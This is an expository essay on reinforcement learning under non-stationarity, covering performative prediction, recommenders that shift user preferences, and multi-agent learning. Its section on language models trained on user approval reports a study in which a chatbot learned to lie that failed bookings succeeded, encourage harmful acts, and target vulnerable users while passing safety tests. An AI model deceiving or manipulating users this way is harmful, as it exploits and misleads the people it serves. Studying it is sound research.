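Bowling and Elelimy's answer is hindsight rationality. It asks whether an agent would have done better, in the situations it actually met, by changing its behaviour in some systematic way. Let σ be the agent's learning rule, which selects a policy after each history hₜ, and let φ be a deviation, a rule that replaces each selected policy with another. The deviation regret is

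(1/T) Σₜ { E[Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ rᵢ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ rᵢ | σ, hₜ] }

where the inner sums run from step t to step t + H, and H is long enough for later rewards to count for little. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret approaches zero for every one of them, whatever the environment.

For a ride-matching service, one deviation is to always send the nearest driver. The evaluator starts with the city as the service left it at noon and compares what would happen over the next few hours with and without nearest-driver matching. The evaluator then repeats this comparison for all other moments and averages the results. This average makes sense even if no state recurs.

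Nobody can observe what the deviation would have earned, but Bowling and Elelimy argue that it can be estimated. An agent that randomises enough sometimes acts as the deviation would, and giving those occasions more weight yields an unbiased estimate. The estimate can be very noisy. If the agent matches the deviation with probability one half at each of ten steps, on average only one run in 1,024 follows it throughout, and that run must count 1,024 times.

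An agent following the deviation from the beginning would have met different situations. The measure leaves this out by design, starting each comparison from the agent's own history to avoid guessing at a past that never happened. The drawback is clearest when an agent does lasting damage. A service that drives away all its customers in the first month has no regret afterwards, because no other policy could earn anything either. As T grows, the first month's contribution to the average regret shrinks to zero.

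Bowling and Elelimy accept a related objection, that deviation regret cannot rank agents. Two agents create different histories, so the one with lower regret may have adapted better, or its earlier actions may have left it with fewer good options. They see deviation regret as a test of whether an agent adapts well to its circumstances and concede that comparing agents may still require total reward. A company choosing between two matching systems needs such a comparison, which Lyft's experiment provided.

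### Continual learning or a frozen policy

Behdin and colleagues apply the argument to systems already in use. They claim that a system should keep learning if it lacks the resources to find an optimal policy and still receives a trustworthy reward signal. They expect such a system to face the effects of its own actions, changes in the environment, changes in what its owners want and situations absent from its training. Following earlier work by Abel and others, they define a continual learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning.

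That definition depends on what counts as a policy, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed rule that takes last week's trips as input and produces today's matches can be described as either a learner or a frozen policy. The practical choice is between a system that updates itself and one that people retrain when they see fit.

Their second example is Cursor Tab, which predicts programmers' next edits and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company collects responses to its suggestions, updates the model and releases it again, all within one and a half to two hours. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so old responses soon stop being useful. According to the company's own figures, cited by Behdin and colleagues, the system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

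These figures imply that, if users had as many opportunities as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer, which is an improvement for anyone distracted by bad suggestions. But the figures do not show how much of the benefit came from learning from users at all and how much came from doing so every two hours. The reward also covers only a single suggestion, so it does not reflect whether the accepted code caused trouble later.

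Freezing a policy has practical advantages. Developers can test it thoroughly before release and know that the tested version is the one in use. A system that keeps learning can get worse if it learns from a broken sensor or a misleading reward, and it also complicates other teams' work. Sébastien Martin, who co-wrote the Lyft study, explained in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that a pricing team running an experiment wants everything else to stay constant, which is difficult if the matching algorithm keeps changing.

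Some tasks also leave nothing more to learn, such as checkers, which a program has solved. Others change slowly enough for occasional retraining to suffice. Suppose a frozen policy's daily loss grows by $100 each day after training, and retraining and testing cost $5,000. Retraining every ten days then minimises the average cost, at $1,000 a day, half from outdated behaviour and half from retraining. A continual learner is worth having only if its monitoring, its mistakes and any remaining delay in adapting cost less than that. If losses grow a hundred times faster, the best interval shrinks to one day and the cost rises to $10,000 a day, which makes continual learning much more attractive.

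Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy that was safe when tested may not stay safe. Conditions change after the test, and the policy's performance may decline until someone notices. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch on if the learner starts making bad decisions. They accept that frequent retraining is a form of continual learning, and object mainly to having people decide when to retrain.

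Lyft could largely settle the question for ride matching by freezing a copy of its value function, with time of day included, and alternating it with the version that keeps learning. Azagirre and colleagues report no such test. If the frozen copy did almost as well for a month, most of the gain would have come from planning ahead, and the company could retrain monthly. If it fell behind within days, continuous learning would be worthwhile.

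## A recommender system that changes its users

Freezing a copy of Lyft's value function would be a fair test because most changes in a city, from the weather to the concert calendar, happen regardless of where the company sends its drivers. A recommender system, which chooses the next story or video for each user, can make its own policy out of date by changing what users want. Someone who sees sensational headlines every day for a month may come to want more of them. The company then judges the system by clicks that reflect tastes the system helped to form.

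### Predictions that change what they predict

The simplest version of the problem has no states. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write D(m) for the distribution of data that results from using model m. The performative risk of m is its expected loss on those data:

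PR(m) = E[ℓ(Z; m)], with Z drawn from D(m)

A model m is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on D(m), the data that m produces. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives back the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a recommender. Half the users like sport and click on a sports story with probability 0.7, and the other half click with probability 0.3. The system predicts 0.5 + k for the first group and 0.5 − k for the second. A high prediction gives the story a prominent place, which raises the first group's click rate by 0.2k. A low prediction reduces the second group's click rate by the same amount. Starting from k = 0, the company sees click rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and retrains to k = 0.2. The rates then become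 0.74 and 0.26, so the next value of k is 0.24, and with further retraining k settles at 0.25. At that point the predictions match the click rates of 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean squared error of 0.1875.

The performatively optimal value is k = 1/3. With this value, the model predicts 0.83 for users who click with probability 0.77, so its predictions are too extreme. But they push the two groups further apart, and people with stronger tastes are easier to predict, which reduces the error to 0.1833. The optimal model is better only by the company's measure of error, which it lowers partly by changing the users.

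Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. More precisely, the gradient of the loss must change at a rate of at most β, and the loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. The sensitivity ε, which limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model, must be less than γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the sports example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time. Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one of these conditions is not met. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 for ever.

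They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the sensitivity is low and the loss curves strongly. The guarantee weakens quickly outside that range. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

### When the policy determines the rules

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to MDPs. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP with its own transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π, while the states and actions stay the same. This drops the standard assumption that changing π leaves P and r unchanged.

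Let V(π; π′) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the MDP that π′ produces. Then

π is performatively optimal if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′

π is performatively stable if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′

The first definition compares policies after users have responded to each one, while the second compares all policies in the environment that π has produced.

Mandal and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to show that a stable policy can earn less than an unstable one. Let p be the probability of choosing action a, and let the rewards be 0.5 − 0.2p for a and 0.5 + 0.2p for b. A policy with p = 0.25 earns 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, or 0.525 on average. A company that retrains on these figures will switch entirely to b. But b earned more only because the old policy sometimes chose a. Both actions now earn 0.5, so the company has no reason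 to switch back. Something similar could happen to a video service that replaces its documentaries with comedies, if the occasional documentary had kept viewers from tiring of comedy.

Repeated retraining reaches a stable policy, they prove, if rewards and transitions respond weakly enough to the policy or if the learner adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of ν(s, a)², where ν(s, a) is again the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The result is a policy that is stable for the penalised problem and approximately stable for the original one. The condition on the penalty is

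λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is once more the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, λ has to exceed about 2 million. With two actions, the penalty is then at least 4.9 million, while rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 10. The penalty would determine the policy almost entirely. This is a sufficient condition, and retraining may well converge with a far smaller penalty, but the theorem offers little practical assurance.

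*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extended the convergence results to MDPs with many states but a simple linear structure. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticized all earlier work for seeking only stable policies, and aimed to find optimal ones. The sensitivity conditions remain a limitation, and *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes them as strong assumptions.

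Both frameworks also keep a form of stationarity. Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same data, and Mandal and colleagues let the MDP depend only on the current policy. A credit rule may come close to meeting this assumption if each year brings new applicants who respond to the rule in force. But a recommender serves the same people for years, and their responses depend on what it showed them before.

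### Twenty days of news or forty

Suppose a user values a day of news at 1 and a day of clickbait at 0.6. After ten days of clickbait, the user permanently values news at 0.5 and clickbait at 1.2. A policy of showing only news is worth 1 a day at the start but 0.5 a day after the change, so the policy alone does not determine the rewards.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set of possible "cognitive states" θ, which cover whatever in a person affects their evaluations, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describe how an action changes both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can evaluate any step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different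 cognitive state.

The total for each policy therefore depends on whose evaluation goes into it:

| Preferences used for scoring | News, 20 days | Clickbait, 20 days | News, 40 days | Clickbait, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of each day | 20 | 18 | 40 | 42 |
| Those of the first day | 20 | 12 | 40 | 24 |
| Those of the last day | 20 | 24 | 40 | 48 |

If each day is scored by the user's preferences on that day, clickbait falls 4 behind news over the first ten days, then gains 0.2 a day on it and overtakes it after day 30. Clickbait never overtakes news if every day is scored by the user's preferences on the first day.

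Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks or viewing time as they occur, which in effect scores each day by the user's preferences on that day. Carroll and colleagues study a class of simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that in these cases such scoring favours changing the user whenever the new preferences allow a higher average reward and the horizon is long enough. No one at the company needs to intend this, because the user's tastes are part of the environment and affect future reward, like the positions of Lyft's drivers.

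Shortening the horizon to 20 days would solve the problem in this example, but a short horizon can cause problems in others. Suppose news is worth 1 each day, while clickbait is worth 1.4 on the day it appears but disappoints the user so much that everything shown afterwards is worth only 0.5 a day. A system with a one-day horizon chooses clickbait, but one with a two-day horizon chooses news, because two days of news are worth 2 and clickbait followed by anything else is worth 1.9. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example and note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

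### Preferences in the state

Enlarging the state restores the Markov property here, as it did for the hidden machine. If the state records the user's current values and the number of clickbait days so far, it contains everything needed to predict tomorrow's values, and one fixed rule governs how they change. The company would have to infer the values from clicks, which makes this a POMDP, a familiar kind of problem.

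The enlarged state still has no reward function until someone decides which preferences to use. The obvious choice is to score each day by the current θ, which favours clickbait over 40 days. The reward could instead use the first day's preferences if the state also records them. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole run can become the reward of an ordinary MDP, if necessary by putting the entire history into the state and giving the reward at the end. An MDP therefore exists for each choice of whose preferences count, and the mathematics does not favour any of them.

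They compare eight answers. The table applies them to the 40-day choice, on the assumption that without the recommender the user would read news elsewhere and keep their original tastes.

| Objective | Rule | Choice | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each day by that day's preferences | Clickbait | Favours changing people when their new tastes pay better |
| Final reward | Score every day by the last preferences | Clickbait | Ignores everything the person wanted before the change |
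| Initial reward | Score every day by the first preferences | News | Locks in the starting preferences, however poor |
| Natural shifts | Score by the preferences the person would have had without the system | News | Gives no credit for helping someone improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but leave preferences to develop as they would have without the system | News | May permit little except doing nothing |
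| Myopic reward | Maximise only today's reward | News | Can still change people, and gives up useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Score by one set of preferences judged correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Require a result at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences, and leave no room for an improvement that all accept | News | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

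Five of the eight choose news, but small changes to the example alter that result. Under initial reward, a user who arrives with the clickbait tastes would get clickbait for ever, even after beginning to regret it. Initial reward can also lead users away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

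ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, depends heavily on what would happen without the system. If the user would read news anyway, even one day of clickbait is a loss by the original preferences, so the recommender may only supply the news the user already had. If the user would otherwise read nothing, which is worth 0, the news and clickbait policies both qualify. Over 20 days, news is worth 20 by the original preferences and 10 by the new ones, while clickbait is worth 12 and 24. Both policies are therefore better than nothing by either set of preferences, and neither beats the other by both.

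Carroll and colleagues doubt that the matter can be settled by finding out what the person truly wants, because methods for learning preferences also pick up passing moods, false beliefs and habits, and nobody has a reliable model for removing them. They also argue that a person's ratings of a change aren't enough to decide whether it is acceptable. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, which he rates at −100 beforehand and at +100 a day afterwards. In another, an assistant can nudge a tired woman to exercise, with the same ratings. Many people would object to the first and approve of the second, so no rule based only on the ratings can match both judgements.

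This argument weakens if the model leaves out something relevant, such as whether the system deceived the person. A richer description could separate the two cases, but choosing what to include would again require judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

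### Learners that shift their own data

Depending on the training method, a system trained only on immediate results may still learn to change its users for later gain, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes.

In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raised the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowered the next step's reward by 1, so constant cooperation gave 0 per step and constant defection gave −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have defected, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies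 of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's own updates still used only immediate reward, but the selection among learners favoured those whose earlier cooperation had raised their current rewards.

Even without a population, an agent trained with Q-learning cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the high reward for having cooperated the step before. This made its estimate of the value of cooperating too high.

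The researchers then simulated a news service. Showing a story increased a user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top story interested them. A small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click on. In 20 paired trials, population-based training with 20 learners improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left.

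Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation. They found that population-based training caused more drift than the ordinary method while accuracy, the measure of success, stayed the same. This happened only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. In less accurate learners, population-based training caused less drift.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from any investment. It reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most versions of the dilemma but did not work well in the news simulation. A remedy that passes a simple test may therefore fail in a slightly more complex model.

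### Penalising a change of taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a neural network on simulated users' past choices to estimate their hidden preferences and how these would develop under a new recommender. The network did almost as well as exact inference using the true rules of preference change. The method requires a known rule connecting preferences to choices, because the same clicks could otherwise fit many different preferences.

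They compared the result with "natural" shifts, which they approximated as the shifts that would occur under random recommendations. For each item a user chose, the measure subtracts the item's value under the natural preferences from its value under the preferences the recommender produced. In the news example, if the user's tastes would naturally have stayed the same, 40 days of clickbait score 30 × (1.2 − 0.6) = 18 and news scores 0. Subtracting a ninth of this measure from the real-time reward lowers clickbait from 42 to 40, equal to news, and any larger weight makes news the better choice. Longer horizons need a larger weight, up to a third.

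In the simulation, reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and a myopic recommender did the same less strongly. Natural preferences drifted the other way. On a metric based on natural shifts, the reinforcement learner did 35% worse than the myopic system, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The penalised system was also trained to do well on this kind of metric, so the 40% gap shows that the penalty works as designed but not that users would be better off. Penalising every departure from natural shifts would also count against a recommender that gave someone a lasting interest in opera.

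### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined the same concern in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they updated the model on the ratings and collected new conversations with the updated version.

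In the conversations, users asked for support with a harmful desire, for a booking when the booking tool was broken, for advice about a risky action, or for views on politics. Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice conversations, it left out the risks, because simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up for the advice conversations is unrealistic.

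At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the users in the support conversations vulnerable. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. An invented example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 80% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, honest advice for everyone gets 79.2% approval and encouragement for everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest honest advice gets 80.2%, which looks to the company like a gain of one percentage point over honest advice for everyone.

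The targeting may be harder with real people. The simulated users came with background descriptions implying, for instance, that a person was gullible or depended on the chatbot, and real users seldom reveal this so clearly. Most of these conversations also test something narrower than preference change. In the support and political conversations, the model gave a single reply and learned which existing wishes to flatter. Only the advice conversations rewarded it for changing what a user did afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard training on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

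Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

### Measuring it in people

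All three sets of experiments used simulated users, so they show what a training method can reward, not how much any recommender has changed its users. Studies of real people provide evidence for the individual steps. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which exposure to a fake news story made it seem more accurate, and the 2022 paper on preference shifts cites experiments in which simple changes to displayed content affected mood, beliefs and preferences. But the 2022 paper also states that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative shifts occur in practice.

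Such a measurement is harder than Lyft's because a switchback experiment relies on the effects of one algorithm fading within hours of the switch. In the news example they never fade, so the low value of news after ten days of clickbait would count against the news policy. A company would instead have to randomly assign users to one of two policies for a long period and then ask both groups about the same items. Comparing clicks on each group's own feed would not show whether tastes had changed, because people who see more clickbait will click on more of it even if their tastes stay the same.

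A trial could also find no change even if the recommender does change its users. In the example, a nine-day trial would find no change at all. If only 2% of users responded as this one does, the average value of clickbait after ten days would rise from 0.6 to 0.612, which a survey of a few thousand people would probably miss.

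## Two learning agents in the same environment

The reader in the news example changed by a fixed rule, whereas a second learning agent changes in response to its own rewards, which may depend on what the first agent does. Suppose agents A and B repeatedly choose left or right at the same time, and A earns 1 when its action matches B's and 0 otherwise. While B plays left with probability 0.8, left is worth 0.8 to A and right is worth 0.2. B then learns from its own rewards to play left with probability 0.3. Left is now worth 0.3 to A and right is worth 0.7, although A's state and available actions have not changed.

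Stationarity fails because agent B's policy is part of the environment that agent A faces, and that policy changes as B learns. The Markov property also fails, because B's recent moves would help A predict B's next move, but A's state does not record them. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat set out formal conditions for this second failure in *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* (2011).

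### Why Q-learning loses its guarantee

Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

In an MDP, each update moves the estimate towards a random sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α at a suitable rate, the randomness averages out, discounting shrinks the remaining error as it does in value iteration, and the estimates converge to the correct values. *Quantum Frog* (2026), a study of two simulated frogs that learn a cooperative game, points out that another agent's changing policy violates the conditions for this result. After each of B's updates, A's samples come from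 a different Bellman equation, so A's estimates have no fixed target while B is learning.

Reducing α over time makes it harder for A to keep up. Suppose A's estimate for left is the average of all the rewards it has received from left, which means α shrinks with each try. After 1,000 tries at an average of 0.8, A needs another 1,500 at an average of 0.3 before the estimate falls to 0.5. With a constant α, the estimate adapts faster but never settles, as in the ride-matching service.

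A can still adapt to B if B eventually stops changing. But in matching pennies, both agents might keep changing forever. A earns 1 when the two actions match, and B earns 1 when they differ. If B mostly plays left, A learns to play left, so B learns to play right. A then switches to right, and B goes back to left.

A small calculation shows how this can get worse over time. Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B play left. A's expected reward is 1 − p − q + 2pq, and B's is p + q − 2pq. Suppose both agents repeatedly adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their own expected reward, with a step size of 0.1:

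p ← p + 0.2(q − ½)

q ← q − 0.2(p − ½)

If the probabilities p and q both start at exactly ½, they stay there. From any other starting point, the pair (p, q) circles (½, ½) about once every 32 steps, and the distance between the two points grows by 2% a step. A distance of 0.1 becomes 0.5 after about 82 steps. A smaller step size slows this outward spiral but does not reverse it.

### Markov games

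One way to restore stationarity is to include every agent's action in the rules. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b) and a separate reward function for each agent. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 for two players with opposed interests, and Michael Littman proposed them as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. In the matching example, A earns 1 when both agents play left, whatever B has learned, so the rules are stationary.

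Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, writes out how a stationary game can still look non-stationary to one of its players. If B follows policy πₑ during episode e, A faces an ordinary MDP with

Pₑ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) πₑ(b | s)

Rₑ(s, a) = Σ_b r(s, a, b) πₑ(b | s)

where r is A's reward function in the game. P and r do not depend on the episode, but Pₑ and Rₑ change whenever B updates its policy. They cannot change much faster than B does. If no probability that B assigns to any set of actions changes by more than D, A's expected rewards change by at most 2D times the largest possible reward. In the matching example D is 0.5, so the bound is 1, and the value of left actually falls by 0.5.

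In a Markov game, A's best policy depends on B's, so A no longer has a single optimal policy. The usual replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose heads or tails with equal probability. An agent may therefore need to randomise even when it sees the full state, which is never necessary in an MDP.

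Shapley proved that each state has a definite value when two players have opposed interests. Littman's learning method uses this by replacing the maximum in Q-learning with the best result A can guarantee against any opponent. This cautious standard can earn A less than it could get against a predictable opponent. If the opponent in matching pennies plays left 80% of the time, the equilibrium policy earns A 0.5 a round, while always playing left earns 0.8.

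When the agents' interests are not opposed, a game may have several equilibria. If B also earns 1 for matching, the agents are in equilibrium when both play left, both play right or both toss a coin. Each agent earns 1 a round in the first two equilibria and 0.5 on average in the third, but A cannot tell from the definition of an equilibrium which one B will choose.

### Learning as if nobody else were there

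An independent learner uses a single-agent method and treats the other agents as part of its environment. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compares such learners with others that estimate the value of joint actions and model their partners' strategies. It also examines how the game's structure and the agents' exploration affect whether Q-learning reaches the best equilibrium or a worse one.

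Two agents that learn at the same time can settle on a worse outcome than the best one available. In an invented example, two robots are carrying a table past a pillar, and each can go left, go right or wait. They each earn 10 if they pass on the same side, lose 20 if they go opposite ways, earn 2 if both wait and earn 0 if only one waits. While both choose at random, going left or right earns an average of (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3, and waiting earns an average of 2/3. Both robots therefore learn to wait. Neither can then gain by moving alone, so they keep earning 2 when they could earn 10. This can happen even if each robot knows the value of every joint action, because weighting those values by its partner's past choices gives the same averages.

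*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant method for cooperative tasks. During training, a "critic" estimates values from the full state and the actions of all the agents. Each agent's policy uses only its own observations, so the agents can act without the critic after training. Because the critic receives B's action as an input, it does not have to average the immediate reward over B's changing behaviour, though its estimates of later rewards still depend on B's policy. The method requires someone to control the training of every agent. The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million.

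Independent learning often works well despite the lack of a guarantee. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that mix cooperation and competition, compares seven independent algorithms with nine that use centralised training. Independent learning consistently did as well or better in the two classes of task that reward sustained reciprocity, but centralised training did better in the two that reward coordination or the control of free-riding. Centralised training had seemed to give modest but reliable gains on earlier benchmarks with purely cooperative tasks.

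*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) likewise describes independent learners with deep neural networks as often competitive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, however, says they are likely to struggle in competitive tasks and complex cooperative ones. Both views are compatible with the theory, because learning can still succeed when a convergence proof fails. If B changes slowly or settles early, A may have enough time to learn a good response.

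### Putting the other learner into the state

A can plan for B's learning if the state includes everything that determines B's next action and next update. Suppose B imitates A. After each round, B moves q, its probability of playing left, a tenth of the way towards 1 if A played left, or towards 0 if A played right. A earns 1 when both play left, 2 when both play right and 0 otherwise. If q starts at 0.8, A expects to earn 0.8 in the first round by playing left and 0.4 by playing right. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, always playing left earns an expected total of 8.9 and always playing right earns 11.6, because B gradually follows A to the right. An agent whose state includes q can find the advantage of playing right by ordinary planning.

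Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), one of the independent algorithms in *Coopetition-Gym*, similarly looks several steps ahead at how the opponent's learning will respond. But a real opponent may be a neural network with millions of weights and a memory of earlier rounds, none of which A can see. Malenfant notes that adding such hidden memory to the state may leave A with a POMDP rather than an MDP it can observe. To update its beliefs in a POMDP, A would have to know how B learns.

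### When each agent models the other

A could instead try to infer B's policy from its behaviour. A starts with a list of candidate policies, which may include learning rules, gives each a prior probability and updates them by Bayes' rule. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that this method does not require stationarity. If B's true policy is on the list with positive probability, a condition called the grain of truth, A's predictions converge to the true probabilities even while B is changing. The total expected prediction error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ w, where w is the prior probability of B's true policy. For example, a prior of 1/1,024 limits the total expected error to 10 bits over all time.

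Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this fact in 1993 to prove that players' behaviour in a repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player sees the others' actions, has a grain of truth and plays a best response to its predictions.

The lists of possible opponents are hard to write. In matching pennies, suppose each agent considers only opponents that play left with some fixed probability. A's best response is then to play whichever action B has played more often. This policy depends on B's past actions, so it is not on B's list. If B adds it, B may learn to predict A's next move and play the opposite, a policy that is not on A's list. Each addition to one agent's list changes that agent's best response, which may then have to be added to the other agent's list. The additions stop only if each list already contains the best response that the other agent would compute from its own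 list.

Algorithms that anticipate an opponent's learning often implicitly assume, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, that the opponent learns without anticipating the learning of others. This assumption avoids a regress in which each agent anticipates the other's anticipation, but it is false for both agents when two such agents meet.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Meulemans and colleagues change what the candidates on the list describe. Each candidate is a "universe", λ, which gives a probability to every sequence of actions and observations together, including the agent's own actions. The agent combines the universes into one prediction for any history h:

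ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) λ(h)

where w(λ) is the prior probability of λ. This yields a self-model, ρ(a | h), which predicts the agent's own next action, and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which predicts the next observation and reward, e, after action a. In the basic version, the agent uses the environment model to find the policy with the highest expected reward and takes its next action. It then updates the weights of the universes twice, first on the action it took and then on what it observed.

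A simpler version of the agent needs less planning. It compares the available actions by assuming that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns to predict these improved choices, the agent in effect plans further ahead.

A standard Bayesian agent updates only on observations, because it treats its own action as a free choice that contains no information about the world. Updating on the action as well matters when B may resemble A, as two AI systems built from the same base model do. After acting, A gives more weight to universes in which agents like A take that action, and in some of them B is such an agent. A's action is then evidence about B's action, though it doesn't cause it. Under evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues adopt, an agent can use such evidence when choosing an action, whereas under causal decision theory it considers only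 the action's effects.

### Cooperation between copies

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Meulemans and colleagues use, both agents earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. An agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

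In one model, two identical agents play a game repeatedly with a discount factor of zero. Neither gives any weight to later rounds, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. The agents don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from a large population of policies.

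Let β be A's current probability that B is a copy, and c the chance that an unrelated B would cooperate. The expected rewards are

cooperate: 2β + 2(1 − β)c

defect: β + (1 − β)(1 + 2c) = 1 + 2(1 − β)c

The terms in c are the same, so A cooperates when β is greater than ½.

With α = 0.1, both agents begin by defecting. A copy is certain to make the same choice, but an unrelated agent might not. If an unrelated agent has a one-half chance of defecting in each round, each mutual defection doubles the odds that B is a copy, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and then 16:9. After four rounds β is 0.64, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

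This result depends on the prior. If a fifth of the population always defects against a defector, mutual defection can multiply the odds by at most five, so they never rise above 5:9 and the agents defect for ever. In general, cooperation requires α > m/(1 + m), where m is the share of the population that always defects in this situation. For m = 0.2, α must exceed one sixth. Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to defend a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That is a reason to favour the copy hypothesis, but another reasonable prior could still put α below the threshold.

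A causal decision theorist would object that A's choice cannot change B's, so A should defect and take the extra point. An evidential decision theorist would reply that if B is a copy, A never defects while B cooperates. If B is instead an unrelated agent that always defects, A loses only one point in the fifth round. It then sees that the actions differ, rules out the copy hypothesis and goes back to defecting.

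### What the new equilibria assume

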